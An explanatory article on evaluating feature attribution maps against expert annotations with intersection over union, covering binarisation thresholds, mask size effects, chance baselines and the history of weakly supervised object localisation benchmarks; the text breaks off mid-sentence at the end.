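# Scoring feature attributions against expert annotations with intersection over union

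## What is compared, and how IoU is computed

A neural network that reads a chest X-ray returns a label and a probability but doesn't show which parts of the image led to them. Feature attribution methods offer one kind of explanation by giving each pixel, word or time step in an input a number for its influence on a given prediction. These numbers form an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heatmap over the image. To test such maps, researchers often ask a specialist to mark the evidence in the same input, then measure how closely the map matches the marked region. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one.

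IoU is a standard score in image segmentation, where it compares the region a model outputs with a reference region. An attribution map consists of graded numbers, so researchers must decide which of them count as "highlighted" before they can measure an area. They do this in many ways.

### The map and the mask

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained networks to detect pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lung) and six other findings. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. For an X-ray that shows an effusion, a map of what moved the network towards "effusion" can be compared with the box where a radiologist saw the fluid.

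The map could come from any of several methods. Grad-CAM, which Faruqui and Dubey used, works on a late layer of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids called channels. As Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, set it out, the method takes the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to each channel $A^k$ and averages it over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative sums to zero:

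$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is typically a smooth blob on a grid of perhaps 7 × 7 cells. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The values add up to the change in the network's output. They can be negative and can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the map looks speckled. LIME needs no gradients. It cuts the image into patches, switches off random patches in many copies, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Each patch gets one coefficient, so the map is uniform within each patch.

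Attribution methods differ greatly in how widely they spread their values. In *READ*, a study of video classifiers, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the cells it takes to reach half of the total absolute attribution. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, needed about 17 per cent, Integrated Gradients 11 to 12 per cent, and their own method 2 to 3 per cent. Among 13 methods applied to heart signals, *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) found several that concentrated their values on the tallest waves whatever the diagnosis, while others spread them across the heartbeat. A cut at half the maximum will therefore select a large area from one method's map and a few dots from another's.

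The expert mask is simpler, with a value of 1 where the annotator marked evidence and 0 elsewhere. On images, it may be an outline or a box. For lung nodules, *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) merged the markings of up to four radiologists and kept what at least half of them agreed on. Annotators mark words in text and stretches of time in heart recordings. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026), the two experts used windows of at least 25 milliseconds in the first part of the beat and 50 milliseconds in the rest.

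Masks also differ in what they represent. In three of the eight *Saliency-Bench* datasets, the mask outlines the pet, object or scene foreground as a stand-in for the evidence, which nobody marked. A box around an effusion includes much healthy tissue, so a map that traced the fluid perfectly would still score below 1.

### Preparing the map

A map is computed for one output of the network, so the first step is to choose the class. If the network misclassifies the effusion, the map for the predicted class will differ from the map for the true class. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the true class in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where they explain classifiers of faults in electrical supply. Dobiczek and colleagues, who have only two classes, "normal" and "abnormal", use half the difference between the two classes' attributions.

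Negative values mark evidence against the class. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, drop them. Chen and colleagues take absolute values, so strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it. Dobiczek and colleagues tried both treatments and a third, which rescales the whole signed range to between 0 and 1. On a map that runs from −1 to 1, this rescaling moves a point with no influence to 0.5, so any threshold below 0.5 highlights points that count against the class.

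A Grad-CAM map of 7 × 7 cells must also be enlarged to the size of the image, often 224 × 224 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement keeps the blocks, while bilinear interpolation smooths the transitions between them. Wall and colleagues show that this choice changes the highlighted region as well as the look of the heatmap. Alternatively, the mask can be shrunk to fit the map. Faruqui and Dubey project the radiologists' boxes onto the map's grid and merge them into one mask. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) projects a tracing of the heart's main chamber onto a 7 × 7 grid and counts a cell as annotated if more than 20 per cent of it lies inside the tracing.

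The last step is to rescale the map, usually by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), a paper on brain tumours, follows this order, setting negative values to zero, enlarging the map and then rescaling it. Rescaling makes every value relative to the peak of its own map. It stretches a nearly flat map to the full range, so that map can seem to highlight a region as clearly as a sharply peaked one. A single extreme pixel also pushes all the other values towards 0.

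### Binarisation

Suppose that one row of twelve cells across the lower chest now has these values:

0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0

and that the radiologist's box covers cells 5 to 9. Binarisation turns the row into a yes-or-no selection.

The oldest method sets the threshold τ at a fixed fraction of the maximum. Setting τ to 0.5 keeps only the cells at 1 and 0.6, while setting it to 0.2, a convention from work on locating objects in photographs, keeps five cells.

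A fixed percentile highlights the same share of every map. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the top 25 per cent of frames or regions, which would be three cells here. Faruqui and Dubey keep the top half, or six cells, which they chose over other shares because it gave more promising results. Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also cut at the median, but they compare the maps of two networks with each other and use no expert mask.

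A size-matched threshold highlights the same number of cells as the annotation covers. The box covers five cells, so the five highest values count as highlighted. Chen and colleagues use this rule so that the score depends on where the values lie and not on how large a region the threshold produces. Their mask comes from the simulation that generated the signals, so its size is known exactly. The drawback is that the rule uses part of the answer, since nobody knows the size of the effusion before a radiologist has marked it.

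Otsu's method, which Wall and colleagues use, finds a threshold from the map alone. It treats the values as a mixture of a low group and a high group and looks for the cut that separates them best:

1. List every possible cut between two neighbouring values.
2. For each cut, compute the share of cells below and above it, $w_0$ and $w_1$, and the mean value of each group, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$.
3. Compute the variance between the groups, $w_0 w_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$.
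4. Keep the cut at which this number is largest.

In the row above, a cut between 0.25 and 0.4 puts four cells in the high group, with a mean of 0.6125, and eight in the low group, with a mean of 0.0875. The variance between groups is ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.525², or 0.0613. It drops to 0.0590 with three cells in the high group and 0.0550 with five, and cuts further out give lower values. Otsu's method therefore highlights cells 4 to 7. Wall and colleagues prefer it to a fixed 0.5 because heatmap values follow no standard curve that would make 0.5 a natural boundary. However, the method returns a cut for any map whose values vary, even one with no real division into two groups.

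The remaining family of thresholds is tuned on annotated data. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out images, without using the test masks. Dobiczek and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that gives the best overlap with the experts' annotations. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, tune the threshold separately for each brain scan in the test set. They search from the 70th to the 97th percentile and keep the threshold that best fits that scan's own tumour mask. The chosen thresholds ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile, so the thresholded region covered about 4 to 29 per cent of the image before a further step removed specks and filled gaps.

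That last procedure measures how well a map could score if someone who knew where the tumour was chose the threshold. Researchers in segmentation treat it that way. *AutoThreshold* (2026) compares three usable rules (a fixed 0.5, a threshold chosen on validation images, and Otsu's method) and reports the threshold chosen on the true mask only as an oracle, an upper bound for the others. Settings other than the threshold can also be tuned on the true mask. Otsu's method needs no mask, but Winsor-CAM has its own percentile setting, and for their main results Wall and colleagues tried eleven values of it on each image and reported the highest IoU.

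| Rule | Cells highlighted in the row | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the maximum | 2 | *AutoThreshold*, as one baseline |
| Top 25 per cent | 3 | Trędowicz and colleagues, video |
| Otsu's method | 4 | Wall and colleagues, photographs and polyps |
| 20 per cent of the maximum | 5 | object localisation |
| Size-matched | 5 | Chen and colleagues, electrical signals |
| Tuned for the best Dice coefficient | 5 | Dobiczek and colleagues, heart signals; Nguezet and colleagues, brain scans |
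| Top half | 6 | Faruqui and Dubey, chest X-rays |

All but one of the works in the table date from 2026, and their rules turn the same map into anything from two to six cells. Segmentation has a milder form of this problem. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) shows that one formula applied to the same predictions can give the score at a single cut, at the best cut or averaged over cuts. It concludes that a metric's name is often not enough to identify what someone measured.

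### The score and its average

Once the attribution and the expert mask are both binary regions, IoU is computed from three counts. True positives (TP) are cells in both regions, false positives (FP) are highlighted cells outside the mask, and false negatives (FN) are mask cells that were not highlighted.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

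With Otsu's cut, the highlighted region is cells 4 to 7 and the mask is cells 5 to 9. They share three cells, one highlighted cell falls outside the mask, and two mask cells are not highlighted. IoU is 3/6 = 0.5, the Dice coefficient is 6/9 = 0.67, precision is 3/4 = 0.75 and recall is 3/5 = 0.6. For a single case, Dice equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so the two metrics always rank regions in the same order, and Dice is higher when the overlap is partial. Under a size-matched threshold, the numbers of false positives and false negatives are equal, so precision, recall and Dice are also equal.

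Some studies count a case as correct if its IoU exceeds a match threshold δ, often 0.5. The row above has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so at that threshold it counts as correct only if the code uses "at least" rather than "greater than". δ is applied to the IoU score, after τ has been applied to the values of the map.

Most studies then average the per-image scores, as Zhang and colleagues do. The alternative is to add up the intersections and the unions across all images and divide once. Suppose a large effusion has 800 shared pixels in a union of 1,000 and a small one has none in a union of 100. The mean IoU is 0.40, but the pooled IoU is 800/1,100, or 0.73, because the large effusion counts for more. Studies also need a rule for cases with no mask, such as healthy X-rays. Chen and colleagues leave out undisturbed signals. *AutoThreshold* adds a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator,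 so an image with nothing in either region scores 1.

The formula that converts IoU to Dice is also no longer exact once scores are averaged. The best method in Nguezet and colleagues reached a mean IoU of 0.259, which the formula converts to a Dice of 0.41, but the reported mean Dice is 0.384. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the conversion curve is concave, so the average of the converted scores is lower than the conversion of the average. Comparing one paper's mean Dice with another's mean IoU is therefore only approximate.

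### Scores that need no single threshold

Three other measures do not require choosing a single threshold. The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies in the expert mask, and reports the share of cases that are hits. The example is a hit because its highest point, cell 5, is inside the box. Mass share, which Rao and colleagues call the energy-based pointing game, is the positive attribution inside the mask divided by all positive attribution. In the example, it is 2.35/3.15, or 0.75. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by lowering the threshold from the map's highest value to its lowest. In the example, it is 0.84.

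These measures can rank methods differently from IoU. On seven types of electrical fault, Chen and colleagues found that LIME had the largest mass share of three methods, 0.41. Occlusion, which hides one stretch of the signal at a time and records the change in the prediction, had a mass share of 0.15 but a higher size-matched IoU than LIME, 0.30 against 0.22. LIME could concentrate its values inside the disturbance without covering the disturbance's full length.

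### Plausibility and faithfulness

All of these scores measure plausibility, which is whether a map agrees with what humans regard as the evidence. Testing faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model used, requires intervening on the model's input. Zhang and colleagues, who call the two properties "alignment" and "faithfulness", test faithfulness by starting from a blank image, inserting the most highly rated pixels first and measuring how quickly the network's confidence rises.

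A map's IoU can be low when the map is faithful to the network and high when it is not. Suppose the network has learned to recognise effusions by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map highlights the tube, misses the radiologist's box and gets a low IoU, even though it correctly shows what the network relies on. Rao and colleagues show a real case of such reliance, in which a bird classifier labelled a waterbird as a landbird because of the background. A map that highlighted the bird instead would have looked better but misled the reader about the cause of the error.

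Trędowicz and colleagues give figures for the opposite failure, in which a map that doesn't reflect the network still scores well. One of their controls is a fixed map that favours the centre of the frame and depends on neither the video nor the network. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, it reached an IoU of 0.32, ahead of Layer-CAM at 0.29 and Integrated Gradients at 0.24, because people tend to film things in the middle of the picture. When the researchers instead measured how the prediction changed as they inserted and deleted the highlighted parts, the fixed map fell from first place to last, with a score of 0.10 against 0.22 for Integrated Gradients and 0.30 for Layer-CAM.

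## How the threshold and the size of the mask move the score

In the chest X-ray example, the IoU of the twelve-cell row ranges from 0.33 to 0.67 depending on the rule that binarises it, although the map and the radiologist's box stay the same. Highlighting the top 25 per cent of cells gives 0.33, a cut at half of the maximum gives 0.40, Otsu's method gives 0.50, highlighting the top half of cells gives 0.57, and a cut at 20 per cent of the maximum gives 0.67. Much of this variation follows arithmetically from *p*, the share of the input that the threshold highlights, and *g*, the share that the expert marked. If *i* is the share in both regions, then IoU = *i*/(*p* + *g* − *i*).

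### The highest possible score

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,g)}{\max(p,g)}$$

Suppose a box covers 10 per cent of an X-ray and the rule highlights the highest-scoring half of the pixels, as in Faruqui and Dubey's study. Even a perfect map then has an IoU of only 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A map that highlights only 2 per cent of the image, all of it inside the box, also has an IoU of 0.20. To pass a match threshold of 0.5, the highlighted region must have between half and twice the area of the mask, wherever it lies.

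*Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) uses a fixed percentile so that every map has the same *p*, and counts an image as correctly localised if its IoU exceeds 0.2. The shared *p* makes it fair to compare two networks on one image, but the highest possible IoU still varies between images with the size of the mask. If the rule highlighted the top 25 per cent, for example, an image whose mask covered less than 5 per cent of it could not count as correctly localised.

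### What an uninformative map scores

A random selection of elements falls in the mask at the rate *g*, so the overlap is about *pg* and

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pg}{p+g-pg}$$

With a quarter of the image highlighted and a tenth marked, this comes to 0.08. With half highlighted and half marked, it is 0.33. The value rises with *p* and reaches *g* when the whole input is highlighted. A useless map therefore scores best when the threshold highlights everything, and a researcher who tunes the threshold freely on the test masks will give it a score of at least *g*. The formula assumes scattered, independent selections. Real maps are smoother, and some researchers, including a group working on heart ultrasound, measure the chance score with random maps instead.

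The score for highlighting the whole image can be hard to beat. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared ten relatives of Grad-CAM, including two of their own, on 1,401 photographs with boxes around the objects and 859 brain scans with outlined tumours. The boxes covered 44.4 per cent of the photograph on average, so highlighting every pixel would give a mean IoU of 0.444. With the threshold at half of the maximum, the best of the ten methods, Grad-CAM++, reached only 0.428. On the brain scans, where tumours covered 3.3 per cent of the image on average, the best method scored only 0.154, but that is nearly five times what highlighting every pixel would give. A reader who didn't know the mask sizes would probably conclude that the methods worked better on the photographs.

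Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also report lift, which is the mass share divided by the mask's share of the image, *g*. A uniform map has a lift of 1 whatever the size of the mask. But lift also has a ceiling of 1/*g*, which is 2.25 for a mask that covers 44.4 per cent of the image and about 30 for one that covers 3.3 per cent.

### When a lower threshold helps

Lowering the threshold admits new elements. Those in the mask enlarge the intersection, while those outside it enlarge the union. Let *I* and *U* be the intersection and union before the change, with *J* = *I*/*U*, and suppose that a share *q* of the *k* new elements lies in the mask. The new score is

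$$\frac{I+qk}{U+(1-q)k}$$

This is higher than *I*/*U* when *qU* > (1 − *q*)*I*. Dividing by *U* and collecting the terms in *q* gives

$$q > \frac{J}{1+J}$$

The right-hand side is half the current Dice coefficient, so it can never exceed one half. At an IoU of 0.25, the new elements need a precision of only 0.20, so lowering the threshold would still raise the score if it added three unmarked elements for every marked one. The threshold with the best IoU will therefore often highlight areas more likely to lie outside the expert's region than inside it.

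In the twelve-cell row, a threshold of 0.2 gives an IoU of 4/6, or 0.67. The next-highest cell has a value of 0.15 and lies outside the box, so including it lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds two more cells, one of them in the box. Their precision of 0.5 is above the 0.36 needed to raise the score, which goes back up to 5/8, or 0.63. IoU can therefore have more than one peak as the threshold falls.

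The same inequality explains why low thresholds suit large masks. Suppose the highlighted region takes up 17 per cent of a photograph and lies wholly inside a box that takes up 44 per cent. The IoU is 0.39, so adding pixels raises it only if their precision is above 0.28. About a third of the remaining pixels are in the box, so adding pixels at random would improve the score. With a tumour that covers 3 per cent of a scan, random additions nearly always lower the score.

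When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues lowered the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.3, the mean IoU of Grad-CAM rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on the photographs and fell from 0.12 to 0.09 on the brain scans. For Grad-CAM++ on one network, the best of three thresholds was 0.3 over all the photographs and 0.7 over those whose object covered less than a tenth of the picture.

The researchers' own method produces compact maps, which scored badly on the photographs. The multi-scale version put 78 per cent of its attribution inside the box in the median photograph, against 64 per cent for Grad-CAM++, but its mean IoU was 0.26 against 0.43. The researchers blame the metric. They have an interest in doing so, but the ceiling on IoU supports their explanation, because a region that covers 12 per cent of the picture can't score more than 0.27 against a box that covers 44 per cent. On objects that covered less than a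 tenth of the picture, the same method had the highest IoU of the ten methods at that threshold.

### One ranking, two winners

In an example image of 100 cells, the expert marked 10. Maps A and B rank the cells in the same order. The top 3 cells contain 3 marked ones, the top 4 contain 4, the top 12 contain 9, and the top 30 and top 60 both contain all 10. The maps differ only in that the values in map B fall off more slowly from the peak. Taking the seventh root of every value in map A could produce such a map, since this leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and raises everything between them.

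| Threshold τ | Cells highlighted, map A | IoU, map A | Cells highlighted, map B | IoU, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 60 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 30 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 12 | 9/13 = 0.69 |

Map A scores higher than map B at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 but lower at 0.8, even though both maps rank the cells in the same order and so hold the same information about location. A fixed percentile would have highlighted the same cells in both maps and given them the same score. Rescaling the values while keeping their order therefore changes IoU at a fixed value of τ but not at a fixed percentile. The ranking of real methods can also change with the threshold. On the brain scans, the multi-scale method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scored twice as high as Layer-CAM at a threshold of 0.3 and less than half as high at 0.7.

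With a fixed τ, doubling every value or adding a constant has no effect if the researcher then stretches the map to run from 0 to 1. But some studies only divide by the maximum. If a map runs from 0.3 to 1, a threshold of 0.2 then highlights the entire image, whereas after full stretching it is equivalent to a threshold of 0.44 on the original scale.

In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found both conventions among methods that locate objects in photographs. They also found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets and network designs, while the scores at the best threshold differed much less. Two of the methods they tested spread the map over more of the object, which can raise the score at a fixed τ without necessarily improving the best overlap.

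One response is to look at every threshold. *Rethinking Localization Map* (2020) plots IoU against the threshold and reports the peak and where it occurs. Maps A and B have the same peak, as they should. But the paper also treats a peak at a higher threshold as a sign of a better map, which would favour map B only because of how its values are scaled. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) integrates IoU over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, but an average over thresholds also depends on scaling. Over the three thresholds in the table, map A averages 0.46 and map B 0.40. Average precision would be the same for both, because it depends only on the order of the cells.

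### Matching the size of the mask

A size-matched threshold sets *p* equal to *g*, which raises the ceiling to 1. If the highlighted region then covers a share *h* of the mask, the intersection is *hg* and the union is 2*g* − *hg*, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{h}{2-h}$$

When the attribution is thresholded to the same size as the mask, covering half the mask gives an IoU of 0.33, two thirds gives 0.50 and nine tenths gives 0.82. These scores are lower than many readers would expect. The size-matched IoU of 0.30 that Chen and colleagues report for occlusion on electrical faults corresponds to covering roughly 46 per cent of the disturbance.

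Even when the selection is the same size as the mask, the IoU expected by chance depends on that size. If the mask covers a share *g* of the input, a random selection of the same size covers a share *g* of the mask on average. That overlap gives an IoU of *g*/(2 − *g*), which is 0.05 for a mask that covers a tenth of the input and 0.33 for one that covers half. When the mask covers more than half, the two regions must overlap, and the IoU is at least 2*g* − 1.

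Chen and colleagues encountered this floor in eight of their fifteen types of disturbance, where the fault runs through nearly the whole signal and almost every method scored about 0.997. Their signals have 640 samples, so if a mask omits one sample, any size-matched selection scores at least 638/640, or 0.997. They therefore also report averages over the other seven types alone. This lowers the mean IoU of occlusion on a single network from 0.65 to 0.26. It also doubles the measured advantage of averaging the maps of five networks, from 0.02 to 0.04, because the eight easy types had diluted the difference.

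At the other extreme, occlusion scored 0.02 or less on notches, which are very short disturbances. Size matching makes a score of 1 possible there, so the low scores aren't due to a limit on the maximum score. The researchers attribute them to the width of the hidden stretch, which at 60 samples is long compared with a notch.

Size matching can also hide a strong second peak. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of an image with two objects, only one of which should matter. The map has a value of 1 throughout the relevant object and 0.8 throughout the other. A size-matched cut selects exactly the relevant object, so the IoU is 1, even though 24 per cent of the attribution lies on the wrong object. In the paper's experiments with synthetic images, the methods scored worse on both IoU and a measure based on shares of attribution when the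 network combined several objects. But IoU showed much less about where the misplaced attribution had gone.

### Small lesions

The score also depends on a region's size in pixels. Suppose a map finds a lesion but highlights a region 2 pixels too wide on every side. For a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, the highlighted region is 14 × 14 and the IoU is 100/196, or 0.51. For a lesion of 50 × 50 pixels, the IoU is 2,500/2,916, or 0.86. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that as a structure grows, the number of pixels on its boundary increases linearly and the number inside it quadratically, so the same error at the edge makes up a smaller part of the total.

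A region that is 2 pixels too narrow on every side scores lower, at 0.36 (36/100) for the small lesion and 0.85 for the large one. A single pixel can make a large difference to the score of a small structure, and regions that are too large or too small by the same margin get different overlap scores. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) list both effects in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, among the problems they gathered from a consortium of 62 specialists.

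Annotators make small errors too. If two experts draw the same 10 × 10 pixel outline of a lesion but place it one pixel apart both horizontally and vertically, their IoU is 81/119, or 0.68. A map that scored 0.68 against one expert's outline would match that outline as well as the other expert's does. For small structures, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends treating the task as detection, in which the method either finds the structure or misses it, and using a lower match threshold δ. Where the annotations are noisy, it also advises adding a score based on the boundary.

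### Coarse maps

The cell size of a Grad-CAM map also limits the IoU, whatever the threshold. If a 20 × 20 lesion lies inside one 32 × 32 cell of the enlarged map and the software keeps the cells as blocks, the best selection is that whole cell, which gives an IoU of 400/1,024, or 0.39. If the same lesion is centred on the corner where four cells meet, the best selection is all four cells, and the maximum drops to 0.10. Bilinear interpolation can produce a region smaller than a cell, but the region's shape depends on the values of the neighbouring cells, and its peak lies at the centre of a cell even if the lesion is near the edge.

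Shrinking the mask to the grid avoids this problem, but a small lesion can then vanish from the mask depending on where it falls. In the heart ultrasound study, a cell counts as annotated when the lesion fills more than 20 per cent of it. A 20 × 20 lesion inside one cell fills 39 per cent of that cell, so the cell counts and a map can score 1. If the same lesion is centred on the corner where four cells meet, it fills only 10 per cent of each, and the mask is empty.

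Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a test that can be done without generating an explanation, which is to multiply the lesion's share of the image by the number of cells in the grid. They argue that a lesion should occupy about four cells, because a square two cells wide always contains the centre of a cell. Pituitary tumours in their scans covered 1.41 per cent of the image on average, or 0.90 cells of an 8 × 8 grid. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3 per cent of these cases, compared with 47 per cent for meningiomas, which occupied about three cells. Adding an earlier layer of the network, with a 30 × 30 grid, raised the hit rate of their own method on pituitary tumours from 7 to 28 per cent.

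Resolution only sets a limit, though. Gliomas occupied about 2.5 cells, almost as many as meningiomas, but Grad-CAM's hit rate on them was 9 per cent. The researchers suggest that the network may be using changes in the tissue around a glioma, which the mask leaves out.

### Boxes in place of outlines

An ellipse fills π/4 of the box drawn tightly around it, so a map that outlined an elliptical lesion perfectly would score 0.785 against the box. Irregular shapes score lower. A fracture, for example, might form a bar 5 pixels wide along the diagonal of a 50 × 50 box, which would fill only 14 per cent of the box.

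Scoring against boxes also rewards maps that extend past the edge of the lesion. If the highlighted ellipse is 10 per cent too large in each direction, its IoU with the box rises from 0.785 to 0.84. The added pixels all lie outside the lesion, but some fall in the corners of the box, where they count as correct. For the same reason, a threshold tuned on boxes tends to be lower than one tuned on outlines.

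When the annotations are only boxes, Choe and colleagues draw a tight box around each connected part of the highlighted region and compare that box, rather than the region itself, with the annotated one. A perfect outline of the object then scores 1, but so does a thin diagonal line from one corner of the object's box to the other, because both have the same tight box.

### Combining many cases

How much small masks count toward a final score depends on whether a study averages per-case scores or pools all the pixels. Pooling weights each case in proportion to the area of its union, so one large lesion can outweigh dozens of small ones.

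If nine images each have a 10 × 10 pixel lesion, a tenth has a 50 × 50 pixel lesion, and the highlighted region is 2 pixels too wide on every side in all ten, the mean IoU is 0.54 and the pooled IoU is 0.73. If the method instead highlights nothing in the nine images with small lesions, the mean falls to 0.09, but the pooled IoU only falls to 0.66.

A researcher can end up with the pooled figure without choosing it. Reinke and colleagues note that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, calculated the Dice coefficient by default over all pixels in the dataset, pooled across images. They warn that well-segmented large structures can then hide errors on small ones in other images. A mean over images can also mislead if one patient contributes far more images than the others. In one of their examples, the method did well on the patient with the most images, which raised the overall average.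 Averaging within each patient revealed much lower scores for the rest.

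## Object photographs and the fixed 20 per cent cut-off

Cutting a map at 20 per cent of its maximum comes from research on finding objects in photographs. In weakly supervised object localisation, a classifier learns only from image labels such as "hen" or "barbell" and must then also show where the object is. Bounding boxes take far more work to collect than labels, so researchers hoped to read the location off the classifier's map. They wanted to locate the whole object, whether or not the classifier had used all of it, and the overlap scores from this field still measure how well a map does this.

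### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. It works for networks that reduce each channel $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer to its average over the grid, then add up the averages using one weight $w_{ck}$ per channel and class. The score $S_c$ for class $c$ is then proportional to the sum of a map $M_c$ over all positions $(i,j)$:

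$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,A^k_{ij},\qquad S_c\propto\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j)$$

The map $M_c$ gives each position's contribution to the class score. Zhou and colleagues turned it into a box and scored the box as follows:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep every pixel above 20 per cent of the map's maximum.
2. Find the largest connected region among the remaining pixels.
3. Draw the tightest box around that region.
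4. Count a success if this box and the annotated box have an IoU of at least 0.5.

The 0.2 in the first step is τ, and the 0.5 in the last step is the match threshold δ. Lowering δ never reduces the success rate, but lowering τ enlarges the highlighted region, which can raise or lower the rate. A box inside the annotated one passes if it covers at least half of the annotated area, so a 71 × 71 pixel box is enough for a bird whose annotated box measures 100 × 100.

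On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the usual test allows five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. The best network failed on 42.9 per cent of the test images when it made one guess for each of its five most likely classes. Zhou and colleagues then tried a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. The error fell to 37.1 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent of AlexNet, an older network that had trained on boxes. The classifier and its maps did not change, and the researchers had adopted the new rule because it did better on annotated validation images.

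They also tested the method on Caltech-UCSD Birds, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and became the field's second standard benchmark. The method found the bird in 41.0 per cent of the images, against 5.5 per cent by chance.

### Five successors and their thresholds

CAM tends to highlight the part that best identifies the object, such as a duck's face, so the box is often too small. Five methods from 2017 to 2019 were meant to spread the map over more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images. ACoL adds a second classifier and hides from it the regions the first one uses most. SPG trains the network on foreground and background masks made from its own maps. ADL drops the most active regions during part of the training, and CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another. In published results, the share of images with both the class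 and the box correct rose from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on the birds and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, the conference paper that preceded their journal article on the subject, checked how each of these methods had set τ. They compared the papers with the published code:

| Method | τ in the paper | τ in the code |
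|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.2 of the maximum | 0.2 of the maximum |
| Hide-and-Seek | as CAM, but varies with the network | as CAM |
| ACoL | as CAM | unknown, on a map stretched to run from 0 to 1 |
| SPG | grid search | unknown, on a stretched map |
| ADL | not discussed | 0.2 on a stretched map, varies with the network |
| CutMix | 0.15 of the maximum | 0.15 on a stretched map |

The ACoL and CutMix papers each describe one way of rescaling the map, but the code uses another. Later researchers did not always notice the differences. For example, *MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) lists CutMix among the methods with a preset threshold of 0.2.

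Hide-and-Seek chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL also compared different settings of their methods on the test images. Choe and colleagues count both practices as hidden supervision, because anyone who picks τ by looking at the resulting boxes already knows where the objects are. They add that a fixed τ treats differently scaled maps unequally, as with maps A and B above.

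Choe and colleagues also argue that image labels alone can't determine where to set the cut-off τ. Suppose a perfect classifier scores each patch by the probability that a photograph containing it shows a duck. If 80 per cent of water patches come from photographs of ducks, but only 60 per cent of patches with webbed feet do (geese have them too), any τ low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. A cut-off can separate the object from the background perfectly only if every patch of the object scores at least as high as every patch of the background. They suggest adding photographs of water without ducks, which would lower the water's score. However, a map that highlights the water would correctly explain this classifier.

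### Scores at the best threshold

To stop τ from deciding the ranking, Choe and colleagues tried every value of it. For $N$ images with maps $s^{(n)}$ and annotated boxes $B^{(n)}$, box accuracy is the share of images that pass:

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),B^{(n)}\big)\ge\delta\big]$$

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_{\tau}\,\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$$

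MaxBoxAcc uses one value of τ for the whole dataset, the one that gives the highest share, and originally set δ to 0.5. The revised version averages over three values of δ:

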